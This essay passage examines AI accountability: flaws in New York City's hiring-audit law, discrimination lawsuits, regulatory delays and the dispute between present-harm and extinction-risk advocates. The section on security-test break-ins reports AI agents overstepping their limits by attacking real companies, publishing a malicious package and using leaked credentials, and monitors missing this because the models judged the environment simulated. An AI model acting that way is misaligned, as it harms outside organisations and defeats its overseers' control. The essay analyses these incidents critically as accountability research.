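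The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad audit results, and that employers would then want better tools. This only works if applicants can find the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

These numbers can't establish that employers are widely breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same software, and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may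 use no such tool, or may use one and have decided that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. An audit that shows a low impact ratio could help start a discrimination case, which can cost much more than the maximum penalty. Wright and colleagues put that penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

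In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe a much longer search. Their team, which included American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) staff, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some employers had erased the record of their first year's audit by posting the second at the same web address.

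Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. That study's 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so a few low ones could affect many reports. Some of the low ratios are probably chance results from small groups.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and 50% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the auditor had left out another 100 applicants of unknown race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the true rate for Black applicants would be 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60.

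Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is very unlikely, as they acknowledge, because the missing applicants would not all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. Both figures appear to include ratios that were already below 0.8, so fewer than 28% would change from a pass to a fail on the milder assumption. Even so, a published ratio of 0.85 is weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8 when half the applicants are missing.

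Some audits reveal little about the employer. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit with few or none of its own applicants in it. As the pymetrics data showed, pooling can also hide a biased result for a particular job. Where real data is scarce, auditors may use test data, and in at least one case the test applicants' scores came from a random number generator. For tools that produce scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have equal numbers by that measure and still interview far more people from one group than another.

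In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the department had checked only companies that had at least tried to comply.

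The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. The first point carries little weight, because most complaints go astray and silence doesn't show that employers are complying. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement, although here they mostly summarise the Comptroller's findings. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having lawyers check their audits under legal privilege, which would keep any flaws confidential while the employer fixes them.

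### Suing under older laws

Local Law 144 gives job seekers no right to sue, so people who think a hiring tool has wronged them have turned to older laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which he filed in California in 2023, he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday answers that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the task of rejecting candidates.

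If that theory holds, vendors can be held liable under federal discrimination law, whereas New York's law binds only their customers. In May 2025 Lin also allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. She did not decide whether the software discriminates. To prove that it does, Mobley needs the kind of selection data that outside researchers rarely get. As a plaintiff, he can ask the court to order the company to hand it over.

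Kistler and Bhaumik's case against Eightfold relies on an older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under the act, a company that regularly assembles information about people and sells reports on them to employers is a consumer reporting agency. It must take reasonable steps to keep the reports accurate, and an employer must give applicants a copy before rejecting them because of a report. The central question is whether Eightfold sells such reports or merely supplies a tool that employers use to sort their own applicants. The act lets individuals sue, and for wilful violations each can recover $100 to $1,000 in damages without showing a financial loss. In a class action with a million members, that would come to at least $100 million.

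A wrongful arrest in Detroit led to limits on how the city's police use face recognition. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry security picture to an old driving licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The city settled *Williams v. City of Detroit* in June 2024 and paid him $300,000. Under the settlement, police may no longer arrest someone because of a face recognition match alone, or because of a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The city also agreed to train its officers and review the cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for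 four years.

Williams's settlement with Detroit both compensated him and set rules that protect other people, which neither an audit nor New York's law has achieved. But it binds only Detroit, and it came more than four years after his arrest. Williams also had unusually clear evidence. He knew that software had identified him and could show that it was wrong, whereas applicants rejected by a hiring tool usually don't know that software was involved or whether it made a mistake.

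Legal action has since spread from automated decisions about people to chatbots' conversations with them. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states. These cases depend on what the company told the public and what the chatbot told particular users, which an impact ratio does not measure.

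### The retreat from regulation

The federal government now opposes the main legal standard for bias in hiring. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, rests on a real difficulty. An employer whose test produces an impact ratio of 0.7 could raise it by favouring applicants of one race, which is itself illegal. Justice Scalia raised this problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. He suggested that the ban on disparate impact might conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

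The former agency leaders who oppose the opinion have the stronger legal argument for now. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 1971, Congress wrote them into civil rights law in 1991, and the Justice Department cannot repeal a statute. An employer with a low ratio can also look for another test that predicts performance equally well and excludes fewer people, without treating anyone differently by race. Private plaintiffs can still sue, though with less help from federal agencies. Mobley's age claim rests on a separate statute that the guidelines never covered, and New York's audits use a formula from the city's own rules.

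Governments elsewhere have been postponing their rules. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but in 2025 the legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026. The EU's AI Act sets duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for those uses until December 2027 at the latest.

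In the United States, state laws also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. By June 2026, Congress was considering the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state consumer protections for three years, according to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation called the bill's core design "a step in the right direction" but asked its sponsors to tighten the accountability provisions.

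## The dispute with policy centred on existential risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, blames the harm on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed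 campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

Two months later the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). By September 2026 the warnings had become more urgent. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs and governments to cooperate in pacing AI development.

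People in the accountability movement make four claims about warnings of existential risk: that they take attention and money from present harms, that they rest on weaker evidence, that they let companies define the danger and pose as protectors against it, and that they are made without regard for established safety engineering. One can accept any of these claims and reject the rest.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

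Buolamwini argues in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an essay that AIPressRoom republished, that calling hypothetical harms more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She doesn't oppose preventing deadly AI systems, and recommends starting with a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. She also suggests that companies that say they fear their own products could show it by not releasing them.

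Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested something close to this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

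The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both experiments that used that scale. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the second, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the main result in favour of the distraction claim.

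That result is shaky. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after correction for that many tests, the 0.42-point drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that makes a true drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

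So the headlines probably don't make people care much less about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. But the experiments measured public concern, while Buolamwini wrote about resources and legislative attention. Survey participants can worry more about every risk at once, but a committee can't spend the same day on both extinction and hiring software. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The University of Zurich quoted Gilardi's own, milder conclusion that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

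The Algorithmic Accountability Act offers a little evidence on whether warnings about existential risk hindered legislation. Its first two versions lapsed before the pause letter appeared, so the letter and the warnings that followed cannot explain those failures. It is harder to tell whether they hurt the later versions, because those also faced a Republican House.

Some organisations are concerned about both present harms and long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch, a European accountability group, takes long-term risks seriously but objects when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) receives outsized attention. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers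 co-sign new statement*.

### Evidence for a harm that has not happened

The linguist Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the complaint about evidence most directly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that regulation needs science that investigates real harms, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing. Robert Williams could show a court the false match that led to his arrest, and Bommasani and colleagues could count the positions where pymetrics had an adverse impact, but there are no cases of human extinction caused by AI to count.

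People who put catastrophic risk first reply that this is why society can't wait for documentation. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which answers a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people works out at 80 million expected deaths, and even a one-in-10,000 chance works out at 800,000.

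The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the probability, and Bender and Hanna's complaint applies to that number. It is usually based on expert opinion. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. The survey is good evidence that the worry is mainstream among people who know how the systems work, but much weaker evidence that 10% is about right, because none of them has a track record of predicting events like this.

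However, the movement doesn't usually insist on waiting for harm before acting. AI Now's impact assessments were meant to make agencies look for likely harm before using a system. A stronger version of the objection is that existential risks are harder to assess in advance, because an agency can test welfare software on past claims but there are no past AI takeovers to test a model on.

The other argument for acting early is that AI may advance faster than legislation. Even if Congress passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act now, it would not bind companies for years. According to Franzen, Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Even if Amodei is wrong by several years, a legislature that waited for the first catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

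### Who gains from the warnings

Amodei runs one of the companies in question, and some critics doubt the industry's motives. According to the AI Now Institute, its senior research scientist Boyan Milanov argued in September 2026 that "doomerism" has no scientific basis and that the industry's calls for regulation are attempts to set its own standards. When OpenAI and other labs signed a letter warning of a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, his colleague Heidy Khlaaf said in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that OpenAI was "trying to sell you the solution to the very problem they created".

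Alexander, a blogger who takes extinction risk seriously, thinks stories about a corporate plot are "clearly false". Most of the researchers in the survey were academics without company ties. Several company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. Alexander also thinks such a plot would be very stupid.

He is probably right about sincerity, but Milanov's point about standards doesn't depend on anyone lying. A chief executive who sincerely fears extinction can still propose rules that suit the company, and will naturally think its own way of handling the danger is the sensible one. Readers can test this by checking how much the rules each company proposes would burden that company.

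### The break-ins during security tests

The argument about safety engineering became much more concrete in the summer of 2026. After hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems. All four occurred during exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

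In its September assessment, Anthropic is most worried about Claude Mythos 5. To register an email address, the model looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free email provider instead. It used the address to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

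Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who has also audited nuclear plants, thinks "going rogue" is the wrong description of events like the Hugging Face break-in. She told PBS that OpenAI gave its agents an impossible task and the tools for an attack, put them in an insecure environment and didn't monitor them. OpenAI admitted in its report that basic monitoring would easily have caught the problem. The agents worked together because the company had trained them to. She pointed out that a badly built nuclear plant can also run out of control, and nobody concludes that the plant is superintelligent. She said she had proposed nuclear-level regulation while at OpenAI, because people who believed in the danger ought to act like it.

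Milanov likewise blamed companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols, in an October article that the AI Now Institute summarised. Some people outside the movement share this view. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar also treats the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents mainly as failures of containment.

At first Anthropic mostly agreed. In July it called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading and called the behaviour misaligned. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the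 evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to go ahead.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute helps separate the two explanations. The institute ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a failed barrier can't be the explanation here. Unless Mythos 5 accounted for most of the runs, the models must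 have differed in how likely they were to take such action.

Negligence therefore explains how the models in the other tests reached real systems and why nobody stopped them. Anthropic says its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Negligence doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on despite the warning signs, or why Opus 4.7 reacted differently to new evidence. Anthropic's reading accounts for both better, though it comes from the company that built the models. That reading also gives little direct support to predictions of extinction, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything.

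The two sides agree more about the mechanism than their language suggests, and neither side's account requires the software to be conscious or malicious. Khlaaf says the models were pursuing an objective that OpenAI had trained them to pursue. Paul Christiano, until recently head of AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, expects ever more powerful models to "take unintended actions in order to succeed at their task", as quoted in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

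They disagree about what happens next. Ajeya Cotra, of the independent evaluator METR, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf replied that METR had speculated from the agents' messages and written reasoning without seeing the system logs. Her criticism is fair, and it is hard to interpret a percentage of the way to an event that has never happened. But isolation and monitoring may get harder to rely on. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows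 how well the lower rate would carry over to the real internet.

### Auditing the frontier companies

Both sides want outsiders to inspect the companies that build the most advanced models. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety and security claims. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the company. The last level addresses the cheating problem that Goyal and colleagues found.

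Khlaaf asks for much the same access but stricter independence. She wants government to make audits compulsory, as in aviation and nuclear power, and to stop companies from choosing their auditors or what the auditors see. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents would meet only part of this standard. Anthropic promised wide-ranging access, including to staff allowed to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks, compared with the six days outside investigators had at OpenAI. But the arrangement is voluntary, and any extension needs Anthropic's consent.

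The White House plan has a similar weakness. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so a company could hire its auditor before knowing what controls it is supposed to have. New York's hiring law at least specifies what the auditor must calculate.

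The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models, a more drastic demand than the six-month pause called for in 2023. Their evidence includes company leaders' statements about the threat to humanity, so the suit resembles Buolamwini's challenge to the companies to stop if they believe their own warnings. California's unfair competition law generally requires private parties to show that they have already suffered a loss. The plaintiffs may struggle to do so, and warnings about the future are awkward evidence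 of a past loss.

Both sides want audits, but that leaves open what to audit. Auditors concerned with catastrophe might check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, whether it stays within set limits, and whether thieves could steal it. A model could pass all of these checks and still rank Black applicants below white ones. An impact ratio would have revealed nothing about Mythos 5. Khlaaf's proposal to inspect company practices as well as models would cover some of both concerns, but auditors would still need different tests and probably different skills for each.

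The intended beneficiaries differ too. Erin Kistler wants access to her own file, and Derek Mobley wants a remedy for the jobs he says he lost. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so people who fear it put almost everything into prevention. They can reasonably regard an appeals process for job applicants as useful but unrelated to their main concern, whereas it is central to what Kistler wants.

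The hardest disagreement to settle is over company power. Coxon accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, and AI Now used nearly the same words in October when it summarised its senior director Kate Brennan's views on companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". But Amodei wants the leading labs to cooperate, with more outside observers. Someone worried mainly about extinction may welcome that, since a few large developers are easier to watch than hundreds. AI Now wants antitrust action against large technology companies, and antitrust enforcers normally distrust agreements between competitors to slow down. Khlaaf told PBS that an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one had "a shot at working", but could go wrong if the companies still controlled who inspected them.
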